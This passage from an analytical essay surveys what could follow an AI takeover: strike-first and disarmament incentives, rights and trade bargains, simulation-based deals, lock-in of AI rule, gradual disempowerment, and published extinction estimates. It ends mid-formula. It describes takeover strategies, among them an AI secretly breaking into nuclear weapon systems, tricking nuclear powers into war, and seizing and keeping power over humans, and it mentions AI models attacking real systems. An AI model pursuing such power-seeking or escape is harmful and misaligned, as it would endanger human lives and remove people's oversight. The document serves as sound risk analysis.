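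Humans' ability to retaliate also gives the AI a reason to strike first. Nuclear deterrence works partly because neither side can be sure of destroying all of the other's weapons in a surprise attack. An AI that had secretly broken into the systems controlling those weapons might be much more confident of success. Deterrence would end once the AI could disarm people, or once it had enough industry underground or in space to survive anything they did.

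If several AIs were similarly strong, even a weak humanity could be a valuable ally. Suppose two rival AIs each hold 49% of all military power and people hold 2%. Whichever AI the people support has the majority, so both have a reason to treat them well. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* also suggests that killing fewer people might help an AI keep human allies for a transitional period.

Humans might be able to tip the balance between two rival AIs only for a short time. If both AIs doubled their power every year while humanity's stayed the same, people would hold only about 0.06% of the total after five years. A share that small would matter only if the AIs were almost exactly equal and knew it. The AIs could also settle their dispute without consulting humans. And people who help one AI become targets for the other. This is a serious drawback if Christiano is right that war between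 AIs is the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover.

AIs of similar strength might also want reliable property law so that they could trade with each other. The same law could benefit people, because an AI that robbed people might make other AIs fear being robbed next. But the AIs could agree that the law protects only AIs, just as European powers signed treaties with one another while taking land in the Americas. The strong can easily agree on a rule that protects everyone strong enough to fight back, and people would lose that protection once they were too weak to do so.

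### Legal rights for AI

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose a way to make peace worthwhile for both humans and AIs before humans lose control. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), they argue that people and capable misaligned AIs would by default be in a prisoner's dilemma. People want to switch off or retrain an AI with the wrong goals, and the AI knows this. Each side therefore does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, even though both would prefer peace to war.

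The table gives made-up payoffs for such a situation, with humanity's first and the AI's second.

| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Humans keep the peace** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Humans attack** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI is peaceful, people get 4 by attacking and 3 by keeping the peace. If the AI attacks, they get 1 by attacking too and 0 by doing nothing. The AI faces the same payoffs, so both attack and each gets 1.

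Salib and Goldstein would let AIs own property, make contracts and sue for damages, as companies can. They expect that giving AIs only a right not to be needlessly harmed would have little effect, because it would not create any trade. With economic rights, humans and AIs could make many small deals over a long period, and a war would end this trade. Suppose the trade adds 2 to each side's payoff when both are peaceful. Each then gets 5 by keeping the peace and only 4 by attacking a peaceful partner, so neither has a reason to start a war. But a side that expects an attack still does better by fighting, so trade keeps the peace only if each side already trusts the other to be peaceful.

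The arrangement also depends on people having something to sell. If the AI's gain from trade falls below 1, attacking becomes its better option again, even if people still gain a great deal from trade. The same happens if its payoff from winning rises above 5 because it has become stronger or there is more to seize. Rights could therefore delay conflict and give people time in which they might learn to build AI they can trust. But these rights would also let AI systems accumulate wealth legally, which could speed up gradual disempowerment. Once people had lost control, they could no longer enforce the contracts.

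### Payment from aliens and from other worlds

People might survive after becoming useless and harmless if someone else offered the AI something in exchange for sparing them. The most straightforward trading partners would be aliens the AI met while expanding through space. In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares accepts that an AI might plausibly store scans of people's minds to sell to aliens.

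The AI would probably have to wait a very long time to make the sale. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), David Matolcsi estimates that the nearest aliens expanding through space are at least 100 million light-years away, because if they were more common, they would already have reached Earth. Even if the AI and the aliens travelled towards each other at almost the speed of light, they would not meet for about 50 million years. Only an extremely patient AI would care about a sale so far in the future.

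Other proposals involve trade with partners the AI could never meet. In **acausal trade**, two agents that can't communicate each predict what the other would do, and each helps the other only if it expects the other to do the same. Suppose that in one world, humanity builds an AI that shares its values, while in another, an AI that only wants paperclips takes over. Humans in the first world could turn some planets into paperclips if they predicted that the paperclip AI would spare the humans in its world in return. The AI would get more paperclips across both worlds, and more humans would survive. But this works only if the AI cares about paperclips in places it can never reach, and if each side can predict the other well enough.

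Matolcsi proposes a version that an AI could understand without accepting this kind of reasoning. A successful future civilisation would run many simulations of societies that are about to build powerful AI, realistic enough that a young AI could not tell them from the real world. It would then watch what each AI did after taking over:

1. The AI passes if it prevents the creation of dangerous rivals and otherwise leaves people unharmed.
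2. It must also change its own code so that it will never harm them and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It has to do this before it becomes clever enough to find out whether it is in a simulation.
3. If it passes, the civilisation reveals itself and gives the AI ten real planets.
4. If it fails, the best it can hope for is a computer to run on.

An AI that has just taken over the real world can't rule out that it is being tested. Let p be the probability it gives to being in such a simulation. If it spares Earth, it gains ten planets with probability p and loses one with probability 1 − p, so an AI that values every planet equally should spare Earth if

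10p > 1 − p,

which is true whenever p is above 1/11, or about 9%. Later it might become certain that its world is real, but by then it would already have changed its code.

The AI's main loss from sparing people would be the delay to its expansion, which could be worth far more than one planet. Matolcsi would therefore offer each AI more than it expected to lose, and thinks this would take less than a ten-millionth of the successful civilisation's resources. An AI that only wanted to stay switched on would be even easier to bargain with. Matolcsi would guarantee its survival if it handed power to a successor that shared human values, but give it only an even chance of survival if it left people safe and free without handing over power. This might give such an AI a selfish reason to end human subordination altogether.

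The offer would do much less to prevent deaths during the takeover itself. Matolcsi would deduct planets for each person killed, but the AI would value a slightly better chance of winning the universe more than all ten planets. Matolcsi also admits that an AI might not take the idea seriously, or might want things that no decent civilisation would give it. The Claude models that attacked real systems in 2026 are a further reason for doubt, since believing they were in a simulation seems to have made them less careful. For the offer to work, an AI would have to suspect both that it was in a simulation and that somebody would reward it for behaving well there.

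People today also cannot bind the future civilisation that would have to keep Matolcsi's promise. A commenter compares the promise to a child's vow to spend all their future wealth on comic books, which they would ignore as an adult. Matolcsi replies that an adult might well keep a promise to spend a hundred-millionth of that wealth. Another commenter notes that a victorious AI could also run simulations that reward its younger self for ignoring humans. Matolcsi doubts that the AI would offer more than people who were willing to give up several planets to save one.

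### Soares's objections and rival buyers

Soares's main objection is that the successful humans may be too few to offer enough in trade. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, reality constantly splits into branches, and humanity might succeed in some and fail in others. Someone who gives humanity a 20% chance may not know whether it succeeds in nearly all branches or almost none, so they should not conclude that it succeeds in 20% of them. If success required 75 lucky coin tosses, it would happen in one branch out of 2^75 (about 4 × 10^22). Even if the survivors gave up all of their 4 × 10^20 stars, they could offer only a hundredth of a star per failed branch.

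Matolcsi replies that the branches could have separated long ago, when small accidents still affected who was born. A commenter argues that if Soares's work reduces the risk of an AI takeover by just one in ten billion, and Soares's birth depended on a little quantum luck, then a few lucky events could improve humanity's chances by far more than one in 2^75. Soares agrees that 75 coin tosses would very likely be enough if they started fifty years ago, but guesses that they would not be today. Survivors from branches that split off earlier would also have many more failed worlds to rescue, and less reason to care about ours.

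Soares also argued that the survivors could not work out which failed civilisations had really existed, so they would waste most of their resources on imaginary ones. While the two were negotiating a bet, Matolcsi persuaded Soares that this was wrong, because a civilisation could sample real species in its own part of space by watching for those about to build a dangerous AI. Soares then accepted that AIs should take such offers if the simulations were convincing, and that the share of aliens who would give up resources because of an agreement was not vanishingly small.

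This is a substantial concession, but Soares thinks it makes the simulations unnecessary. Aliens who found such an AI could openly buy its humans, for instance by trading it one star for them and then giving the humans another. The humans' fate would then depend on who wanted to buy them and why, and Soares expects the result to be "weird rather than nice".

Friendly buyers would have competition. An AI in another world might offer two planets of paperclips for one planet of staples, and the paperclip AI would have no reason to prefer the humans' offer unless it was better. Other buyers might want people for their own purposes and perhaps alter them. Even kind aliens might prefer to recreate people in their own simulations, which Soares suggests could be simpler than paying an AI to keep them alive.

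Many of these buyers could be satisfied with stored minds. An AI could scan everyone, let their bodies die and sell the same scans repeatedly, but it could sell a living population only once. Matolcsi's prices are meant to discourage this by offering ten planets for leaving people alone but only two for keeping them as simulated minds. That would help only if buyers who preferred people to be left alone made the best offer. Otherwise the AI could make more money by selling copies of people than by letting them live, and anyone who objected to being copied would count as dead under Greenblatt's definition.

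## Whether subordination would last

An AI that spared people in its first years of power, because it cared about them slightly or because somebody paid it to, might not keep sparing them for centuries. People under AI rule could later die out or regain control. Subordination would last only if both were unlikely for a very long time.

### What could make AI rule permanent

Human regimes fall for reasons that might not apply to AI. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue that an institution run by AI could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human.

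Computers can copy a goal exactly. Suppose an AI keeps three copies of its goal, and each bit in each copy has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being wrong. The chance that a given bit is wrong in at least two copies is then about three in a trillion, and more copies would reduce it further. If the copies were far apart, an earthquake or a fire would not destroy them all. The institution could also store whole minds that understood its purpose and could apply it to new cases, whereas readers of the Bible cannot ask the people who wrote it about a new technology.

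Even with exact storage, an AI has to keep learning about the world, which might change its goals. For important decisions, the institution could start fresh copies of the original AI, brief each one differently and let them vote. It could also reset its working systems often, or ban the kinds of thinking that seemed to cause trouble. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are less sure about preventing this drift than about storing goals or fighting off attackers. They are most confident about a regime that stays on Earth for millions of years, since it could stop all progress.

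Several past causes of political change would disappear under such a regime:

- **Foreign enemies.** Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a war and ended after 12 years. A world government would have no foreign enemies unless it met aliens.
- **Ageing.** The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet and Chinese communism changed mainly when leaders died and others succeeded them. AI systems need not age. This may matter less than it seems, because another analysis found that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer.
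- **New technology.** The printing press helped Protestantism to spread. But a regime that already had overwhelming force would be hard to overthrow with a new invention, and at some point there would be few important inventions left to make.
- **Rebellion.** Soldiers can change sides or let a coup succeed, but loyal AI systems would not. They could also outnumber the population and watch everybody.

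Using AI to watch everyone would have been far too expensive in 2022, when it cost about $10 an hour to rent roughly as much computing power as a human brain has. At that price, one AI guard for each of eight billion people would have cost $700 trillion a year, about seven times world output. If computing became a hundred times cheaper and the economy thirty times larger, the guards would cost about 0.2% of output.

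Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman write that killing the population would go "wildly beyond the requirements for stability". A secure AI would therefore not have to kill its subjects to stay in power. But the methods that kept it in power would preserve any goal, so they would protect people only if the AI had goals that protected them.

The argument also does not fully apply to a misaligned AI. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume that somebody has learned to control which goals AI systems have, and they explicitly leave aside what would happen after an AI takeover. A misaligned ruler could copy itself without solving that problem, but it would face the problem if it wanted a more capable successor, and might then have to choose between progress and stability.

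### How people could lose power without a takeover

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose their influence even if no AI ever tried to seize power. They start from the fact that governments and companies need people. In the United States, about 60% of output has gone to pay for labour for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. People also influence governments and companies deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting. But Kulveit and colleagues think that the influence people have because they are needed may matter more, and that we overlook it because people have always been needed.

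The argument then has four steps:

1. **AI replaces people because of competition.** A company that insists on human decisions loses business to one that does not. Companies and workers also stop investing in skills that AI may soon have, which makes people easier to replace.
2. **The economy needs people less.** As wages shrink, people have less to spend, and companies increasingly produce for AI-run businesses.
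3. **Governments need people less.** They can tax AI companies instead of workers, and replace officials and soldiers with machines. Even a dictator needs human guards today, and they may refuse an order to shoot.
4. **Culture needs people less.** An ideology that destroyed its followers used to die out with them. If AI systems could spread it, it could do far more harm.

AI may influence important work before it replaces the workers. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that people will first compete against teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams do better but the assistants distort the values of the people on them, more and more work could stop reflecting what people want, even while people still do it.

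Losses in one area make the others harder to defend. For example, government could try to repair the damage in the economy by taxing AI profits and paying everybody an income. People could then buy food again, but they would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. They could demand more direct democracy in return, but this would make government more vulnerable to whatever AI had done to public opinion. Meanwhile, AI companies could use their profits to influence voters and politicians.

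Kulveit and colleagues' best real example is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue rather than on taxes from its citizens. Such governments tend to be less responsive to their people. This is decent evidence that people lose influence when a government doesn't need their money, but poor evidence that they then die. Citizens of the rich Gulf states have little say in government but mostly live long and comfortable lives. However, their rulers are human and still need people for many things.

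### From lost influence to extinction

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs. Food could become unaffordable even if entertainment were almost free. AI companies might outbid people for land and energy, or the supply chains people need might be neglected because people are no longer important customers.

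Kulveit and colleagues argue that subordination could plausibly end in extinction, because the loss of human power would be global and permanent and human flourishing takes substantial resources. I find this the weakest part of their argument. Bare survival takes very little, and people with no power to demand food may still find somebody willing to feed them. Everyone would die only if competition were so intense that nobody with power spared even the little needed to keep people alive.

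Andrew Critch describes competition of that kind in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). Companies automate their managers, then their engineers. Companies in mining, construction, utilities and robotics come to trade mostly with each other, and eventually form a "production web" that needs nothing from people. Goods are cheap at first, so regulators cannot show that anybody has been harmed. By the time people understand the danger, the factories are well defended and people depend on them. The companies then gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

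This could happen even if no company wanted it. Critch compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant, which keeps going if one person wanders off. Shutting down one company would not help much because its competitors would take over its business. Of Critch's three examples, farmland and fresh water seem more likely to run out than oxygen. Waste heat could also make the planet uninhabitable.

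Today, many industries make money only if people are alive and reasonably healthy, so they have a reason to lobby for a habitable planet. An economy without them would lose that pressure. In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), Critch therefore proposes keeping healthcare, farming, education and entertainment rich and politically powerful. Critch also expects 1–10% of people to accept machines replacing humanity, and to gain power as automation advances. On this view, subordination would be brief. Extinction would most likely become unavoidable in the 2030s, and the last people would die in the 2040s.

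A commenter on Critch's essay asked how these industries could keep their influence if people had no economic, political or military power. Critch replied that they could not, and that humans must keep some power over machines to avoid extinction. The proposal is therefore a way to prevent a loss of control, and would do little after one. Another commenter pointed out that most wealth and political power belongs to people who strongly oppose extinction. The harder problem might be agreeing that extinction was coming and on what to do about it, and AI could help with both if the process took many years.

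### Whether honest AI, ownership and votes would protect people

If AI systems are honest and do what their owners want, it is hard to see who would choose extinction. Shareholders could ask the AI where their companies were heading, and it would warn them if the farmland was disappearing. AI representatives could negotiate for people when events moved too fast for humans to follow. Politicians could win elections by promising to stop the damage. The owners might become extremely powerful, but a few people, not AI, would then rule everyone else.

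*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, considers the related case of companies that AI systems run and humans own. An owner is not naturally inclined to let the AI spend the company's assets on its own goals, but if the company did well, the owner might find it worthwhile to pay the AI a salary to spend as it liked.

Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that human ownership of AI systems would not preserve human control. Many owners would let their systems act on their own, because owners who insisted on supervision would lose out to competitors who didn't. People could lose control this way without any AI system disobeying or conspiring against them. A warning would not necessarily help, since a company that stopped doing something harmful might just lose its business to another.

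Suppose some companies reinvest everything and double in size every year, while others pay a tenth of what they have to their human owners and grow by 80%. If the two groups start out equal, after 20 years the second is only 12% as large as the first, but more than 100,000 times its original size. Nothing could grow that fast on Earth for long, but the example shows how competition could leave people very rich but with almost none of their relative power. They would be in danger only if the other companies could outbid them for something essential or take it from them.

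A milder historical example, cited by Kulveit and colleagues, is the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite a strong initial position. Its members did not starve, so ownership may well protect people's lives for longer than it protects their influence, as long as somebody still enforces property law.

People might also fight back well before they lost control. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that makes the problem worse and leaving out most of what people do when they feel threatened, such as organising and forcing political change. Fear of advanced AI could cause an upheaval before the AI arrives, much as a rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail. Events might therefore take a different course or reverse.

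This is a good reason to doubt that gradual disempowerment is inevitable, but it is less relevant to how long subordination would last. Strikes and boycotts work because somebody needs the workers and customers. Votes work only if officials, or the machines that replace them, carry out the result. The best time to resist is therefore before AI can run the economy and the police without people.

### When AI stops needing people

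Two models from November 2026 examine what happens as AI becomes independent. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, asks when people could remain better off than they were before AI. If the AI doesn't care about people, this is possible only if

x < 1 − θ + γ,

where x is the share of all resources that people need to live as well as before. The AI's independence, θ, is the fraction of its output that it could produce without people. The damage people could do to it in a conflict, γ, is also a fraction of its output.

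In Mohseni's main example, x is 10% if AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands. An AI that would lose 20% of its output without people has room to offer them a good deal. One that would lose only 5% does not, unless people could also destroy more than another 5%. If an AI would lose nothing without people and they could destroy nothing, the right-hand side is zero.

The model shows that usefulness and threats would no longer guarantee people a good life, but it doesn't show whether people would survive. They could fall below today's standard of living without going extinct, and Mohseni agrees that an AI could leave people alone if it wanted nothing they had.

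Mohseni then considers a population of AI systems in which some leave resources to people and others keep everything. The selfish ones grow faster unless somebody catches and punishes them. If other AI systems do the monitoring, it gets worse as selfish systems spread, because they become a larger share of the monitors. The selfish systems take over once their share of the population exceeds

1 − a/(kq),

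where a is the share of resources that the others leave to people, q is the chance that honest monitors catch a selfish system, and k is the fraction of its resources that they remove.

If q is 80% and k is 50%, a selfish system can expect to lose 40% of its resources when all the monitors are honest. If the other systems leave 10% to people, the tipping point is 75%. If they leave 30%, it falls to 25%, so a more generous settlement is easier to undermine. If keeping people alive takes only about a billionth of all resources, as Greenblatt's figures suggest, competition would barely select against doing so, and people might lose their wealth to competition long before they lost their lives.

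Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, return to Butler's idea that machines would treat people well because they needed them. In their model, closely related AI systems share software and hardware, so one fault can disable many at once. Helpful systems grow more slowly in normal times, but they recover better after a failure if people restore them first. Natural selection can then favour helpful systems even if none of them cares about people.

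This protection fails if people can't tell which systems have been helpful, or if AI systems learn to restore themselves. Even if some helpfulness survives, it may not be enough to keep the human population from shrinking. Once AI can grow independently, the decline can also speed up, because a smaller population can restore fewer systems and AI therefore gains less from helping people. If the human population is growing, the same feedback can make it grow faster.

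If AI cannot restore itself, human decline weakens AI as well, and under Lo and Zhao's assumptions people never die out completely. This supports Butler's view for as long as AI depends on people. Neither model can be used to estimate how long that would be, because nobody has measured the quantities that determine it.

### How a small yearly risk adds up

Suppose that people under AI rule have the same chance h of dying out every year. Their chance of surviving for T years is then

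(1 − h)^T.

| Chance of extinction each year | Survive 100 years | Survive 1,000 years | Survive a million years | Time until survival odds fall to half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically zero | 69 years |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | Practically zero | 690 years |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 99% | 0.005% | 69,000 years |
| 0.0001% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 37% | 690,000 years |

A yearly extinction risk of 0.1% might go unnoticed for generations, but at that rate humanity would probably go extinct within a thousand years, and would have a 26% chance of doing so within Greenblatt's 300-year limit. The risk in the last row is close to Ord's estimate of the risk from natural disasters, which Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give as about 1 in 10,000 per century.

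The yearly risk of extinction would probably change over time. If it started at 1% and halved every 50 years, people would have just under a 50% chance of surviving indefinitely. People could therefore survive for a very long time under a very stable regime, even if the transition to it was dangerous.

Uncertainty about the rate also affects the estimated chance of survival. If the rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.001% a year, people have a 45% chance of surviving for 10,000 years, almost entirely because the lower rate might be the true one. Using the average of the two rates would give less than 1%. The chance of long-term survival therefore depends mostly on how likely it is that AI rule would be very safe, and much less on how dangerous it would be otherwise.

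Several features of AI rule would change the rate:

- **Number of rulers.** Rival AIs could fight a war or race to use up resources. A single ruler would remove this danger, but then one change in its goals could affect everybody.
- **Where people live.** One accident could kill two hundred people in a shelter. It would be much less likely to kill billions, especially if they lived on several planets.
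- **Self-sufficiency.** People who can grow their own food and repair their own machines might survive if the AI neglected them. People in sealed habitats that only AI can maintain would not.
- **Industrial growth.** The risk stays high while AI industry is still competing for Earth's land or heating the planet. It should fall if the industry stops growing or moves into space.
- **Deliberate protection.** An AI that valued people's survival could deflect asteroids and stop pandemics, which might make the risk lower than it was before AI.

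Lock-in could therefore make subordination much safer or much more dangerous, depending on whether it preserved a rule that protected people or a plan that slowly destroyed their habitat.

### How people could regain power

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that people might keep their parliaments and formal authority after losing every realistic means of restoring their influence. They might also permanently lose control long before anybody died. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher known as Davidad, who expected humans to lose control irrecoverably within one to five years but to go extinct only after ten to twenty, because robotics is difficult.

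People would have the best chance of regaining control early on, while AI still needed them to run power stations or make chips. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that a regime could first make itself secure for a few decades and use that time to prepare for the next few centuries, so it would not need to be perfectly stable from the start. Each year that people failed to regain control would then make it less likely that they could do so later.

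A fault shared by many copies of an AI could give people a chance to take back some power. Error correction works well when copies fail independently, but a vote among a thousand identical minds won't detect a mistake they all make. In Lo and Zhao's model, people could choose which systems to restore after such a failure. They would lose that choice once AI could repair itself, and after a few generations they might no longer know how to run the economy alone. A war between AIs could also give people that chance, though it could just as easily kill them.

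The AI might also return power voluntarily. An institution could rule out all changes to itself except those made in a few accepted ways, such as by democratic vote. If the AI obeyed those votes, people would not be permanently disempowered, however much it did for them in the meantime. Mohseni recommends making such binding commitments while people can still halt AI development, since they will have less to bargain with later. But the commitments would have to bind an AI that may eventually outwit whoever enforces them.

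We can add recovery to the calculation. If people have a constant yearly chance r of regaining control for good and a chance h of dying out, the probability that they eventually regain control is about

r / (r + h).

If recovery and extinction each have a 0.1% chance of happening in any year, they are equally likely, and there is only a 14% chance that people will still be subordinate after a thousand years. If the yearly chance of extinction is instead 0.001%, people have a 99% chance of eventually recovering. A very stable and protective AI might reduce both chances to one in a million a year. Recovery and extinction would again be equally likely, but there would be a 99.8% chance that people were still subordinate after a thousand years.

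## Estimates of how likely each outcome is

Published estimates of the danger from AI range from well under 1% to over 98%. Some of that spread is real disagreement, but some is because people are answering different questions. Many give a single number that combines takeover and extinction.

### How Greenblatt arrives at 25%

The most detailed estimate of what a takeover would do to people is in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which Greenblatt himself calls low-effort and very speculative. He takes the takeover for granted and asks how likely three causes are to kill everyone. For industrial expansion, he reasons as follows:

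1. There is an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep people alive, because they care a little or because somebody pays them to.
2. There is a 20% chance that a small motive isn't enough, for instance because the AIs are racing each other. That leaves 0.85 × 0.80, or 68%, for people being safe from industrial expansion.
3. There is a 30% chance that the motive is large, meaning that the AIs would give up more than a thousandth of their resources. A large motive would overcome most obstacles, so Greenblatt lowers the 20% to 15%, and the 68% becomes 72%.
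4. Some AIs might not want to expand quickly at all, which brings the figure to about 75%.

The other 25% is the chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity. Greenblatt estimates a 15% chance that it kills everyone, which is included in the 25%.

He adds 4% for AIs that actively want people dead or changed beyond recognition, and 5% for killing during the takeover. The three figures sum to 24%, which he rounds to 25%. Strictly, the 5% applies only if industrial expansion does not kill everyone. If the three causes are independent, the chance of escaping all of them is 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95, which puts extinction at 22%. The estimate is too rough for the difference between 22% and 25% to matter.

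Greenblatt then assumes that about 35% of people die in the cases where humanity survives, so the expected share of people who die is

0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 35% ≈ 51%.

The 35% is consistent with his other inputs. They imply that in worlds without extinction, on average, about a sixth of people die from industrial expansion, about a fifth from the takeover, and a few percent more from active motives. The total is roughly 36%.

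### The input that matters most

Greenblatt believes industrial expansion would kill everyone if the AIs had no motive to prevent it. He gives a 15% chance to the AIs having no motive and 15% to extinction from industrial expansion, and the table treats these as the same 15%. The table changes one input at a time and combines the three causes by multiplication.

| Input | Greenblatt's value | Changed to | Extinction given takeover |
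| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None changed | | | 22% |
| Active motives cause extinction | 4% | 8% | 26% |
| The takeover itself causes extinction | 5% | 20% | 35% |
| AIs have some motive to spare people | 85% | 99% | 10% |
| AIs have some motive to spare people | 85% | 50% | 54% |
| AIs have some motive to spare people | 85% | 10–15% | 86–91% |

Doubling the chance of active malice would hardly change the chance of extinction, and neither would a moderate change to the danger of the takeover itself. One commenter thinks Greenblatt underrates that danger, because an AI with just enough robots to rebuild could trick the nuclear powers into a war. Greenblatt replies that even a large nuclear war would probably kill less than a quarter of humanity. If the commenter were right and the 5% should be 20%, the chance of extinction would still be only about one in three.

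The last row of the table comes from a reader who commented on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* and agreed with most of its reasoning. This reader gives about 1% to AIs caring about people for their own sake, 1% to payment from humans in other branches of reality, and 5–10% to trade with aliens. The first figure is low because, the reader argues, an AI probably would not have taken over if developers had managed to make it care about people in a way that people would recognise. A takeover is therefore evidence that their attempt failed badly.

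This is a good argument that an AI would not have a strong, well-aimed concern for people. It is less convincing as an argument against a weak concern, because an AI could care about people a little and about something else far more. Greenblatt thinks such a small preference is reasonably likely even if developers do only what is commercially convenient.

Another commenter would allow at most a 50% chance that trade saves people and at most a 25% chance that kindness does, and personally expects both chances to be much lower. If the two are independent, even these upper limits give only a 62.5% chance of at least one of these motives for sparing people, which raises the chance of extinction to 43%.

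In his reply, Greenblatt put the chance that AIs care enough to spend a ten-billionth of their resources on people at 35%. He gave a 75% chance that trade would provide enough incentive, provided the AIs care about trading with partners they can't meet and nobody offers more for a different outcome. If the 75% were unconditional, the two figures would combine to 84%, close to the original 85%. The total must be lower than that because the 75% depends on those two conditions.

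Greenblatt had become more pessimistic. He now gave maybe a 35% chance, up from 25%, that industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity or do something equally bad to them, and maybe a 25% chance of an outcome that is effectively extinction. If the second figure also refers to industrial expansion alone, it replaces the earlier 15%, and the overall chance of extinction rises to about 32%. He attributed much of the change to doubt about what should count as extinction, such as whether people have died if an AI copies them into computers without asking.

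He also says that this should not affect anyone's plans much, because a takeover that killed a quarter of humanity would be about as urgent to prevent as one that killed 90%.

### Other views of what follows a takeover

One commenter on Greenblatt's notes expects a takeover to kill 89% of people on average, because intermediate death tolls are unlikely. The commenter argues that people would fight back if the oceans began to heat up, and would either win early or give the AI a reason to kill them all. Hospitals, armies and power grids would also keep deaths down until they failed, and then deaths would rise sharply. The commenter compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

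The 89% looks much further from Greenblatt's 50% than it is. The commenter's overall forecast, which does not assume a takeover, is a 29% chance that AI kills everyone or leaves only a tiny population in a kind of zoo, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. If the middle group loses half its people on average, expected deaths across the first two groups are

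(0.29 + 0.08 × 0.5) / (0.29 + 0.08) ≈ 89%.

The figure seems to count as takeovers only cases where AI kills more than 1% of people. A takeover that hurt almost nobody would fall into the 63% and be left out of the average. If such takeovers made up 10 of those 63 percentage points, the expected share of people killed in a takeover would fall to about 70%. The 29% also includes the zoo, which is a very bleak kind of subordination.

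Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain that everyone would die. *The Problem*, which they wrote with Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), calls human extinction the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's understanding and methods. Their confidence is conditional only on somebody building superintelligence, so it covers both whether AI would take over and whether everyone would then die. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* accepts that a takeover is plausible but rejects Yudkowsky's argument that it is more than 98% likely. Somebody could side with Yudkowsky on the chance of a takeover and still agree with Greenblatt about the chance of extinction after one.

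Nesov is the clearest example of that combination. He treats permanent disempowerment as the default outcome and expects people to survive it as long as the AI cares about them at least slightly. He gives no probability, but his view corresponds to a high value for the input that matters most in Greenblatt's calculation.

In 2023, Christiano gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover, made up of 15% for AI systems that humans build and 7% for smarter systems that those AIs build. He gave an 11% chance that most people die because of a takeover, which implies that a takeover would have about a 50% chance of killing most people.

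Christiano also gave a 9% chance that most people die for reasons other than takeover, such as a more destructive war, within ten years of the first AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. He gave a further 15% chance that humanity ruins its future in some other way, such as by creating a permanent dystopia. Takeover therefore accounted for less than half of his 46% chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future, and slightly more than half of his 20% chance that most people die.

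One person replied with their own figures, putting takeover at 24% and estimating that many humans would live reasonable lives in about half of those cases. The agreement of three people on roughly one half is weak evidence that the figure is right. Christiano warned readers to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure, and the person who replied guessed that the similarity mostly reflected how uninformative such numbers are.

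### Christiano's warnings in 2026

In September 2026 Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit connected to OpenAI, and in November he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. The estimates he gave over those months concern the near future but rest on different assumptions, and news reports sometimes conflated them.

| When | What he estimated | Within a year | Within three years |
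| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September statement | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control, all things considered | 4% | 15% |
| November lectures | AI takeover if developers go as fast as they can | No figure | About 50% |
| November interview | AI takeover | About 10% | No figure |

The first row comes from *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), where Christiano described the numbers as subjective beliefs, not the output of a model. The last row comes from Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), where Christiano said the risk looked more like 10% than 1%, and significantly higher if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. He also estimated perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down.

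The 50% in the table assumes that nobody slows down, so it isn't directly comparable with the 15% from two months earlier. The one-year figures are closer to comparable, and they more than doubled. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month.

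In the lectures, which Wells (2026) quotes at length in *Driverless*, Christiano defined a takeover as a situation where AI systems are pursuing goals and making the decisions on Earth, as humans do today. Anyone who wanted to stop them, including Donald Trump, would be as ineffective as one ordinary person trying to stop the US military. A takeover in this sense need not kill anyone. The definition is wider than Greenblatt's because it doesn't exclude AIs that gain power through honest deals, so a slow handover might count. We should therefore be careful about multiplying Christiano's chance of takeover by Greenblatt's chance of extinction.

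He gave no number for deaths. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the transition, or soon afterwards if people could not keep the environment habitable. He said a takeover would end human sovereignty and self-determination even if nobody died. The September statement also left the likelihood of deaths open, saying that "most people could die" if people permanently lost control of superintelligence.

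The remark that drew the most attention was that, for most people in the room, an AI accident was the likeliest cause of death. Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, made it the headline. It is possible to work out roughly what the remark implies. Suppose that the leading ordinary cause, such as cancer, would kill a quarter of the audience if AI killed none of them. If AI kills a share p, cancer kills a quarter of the rest, so AI is the likelier cause when

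p > 0.25 × (1 − p),
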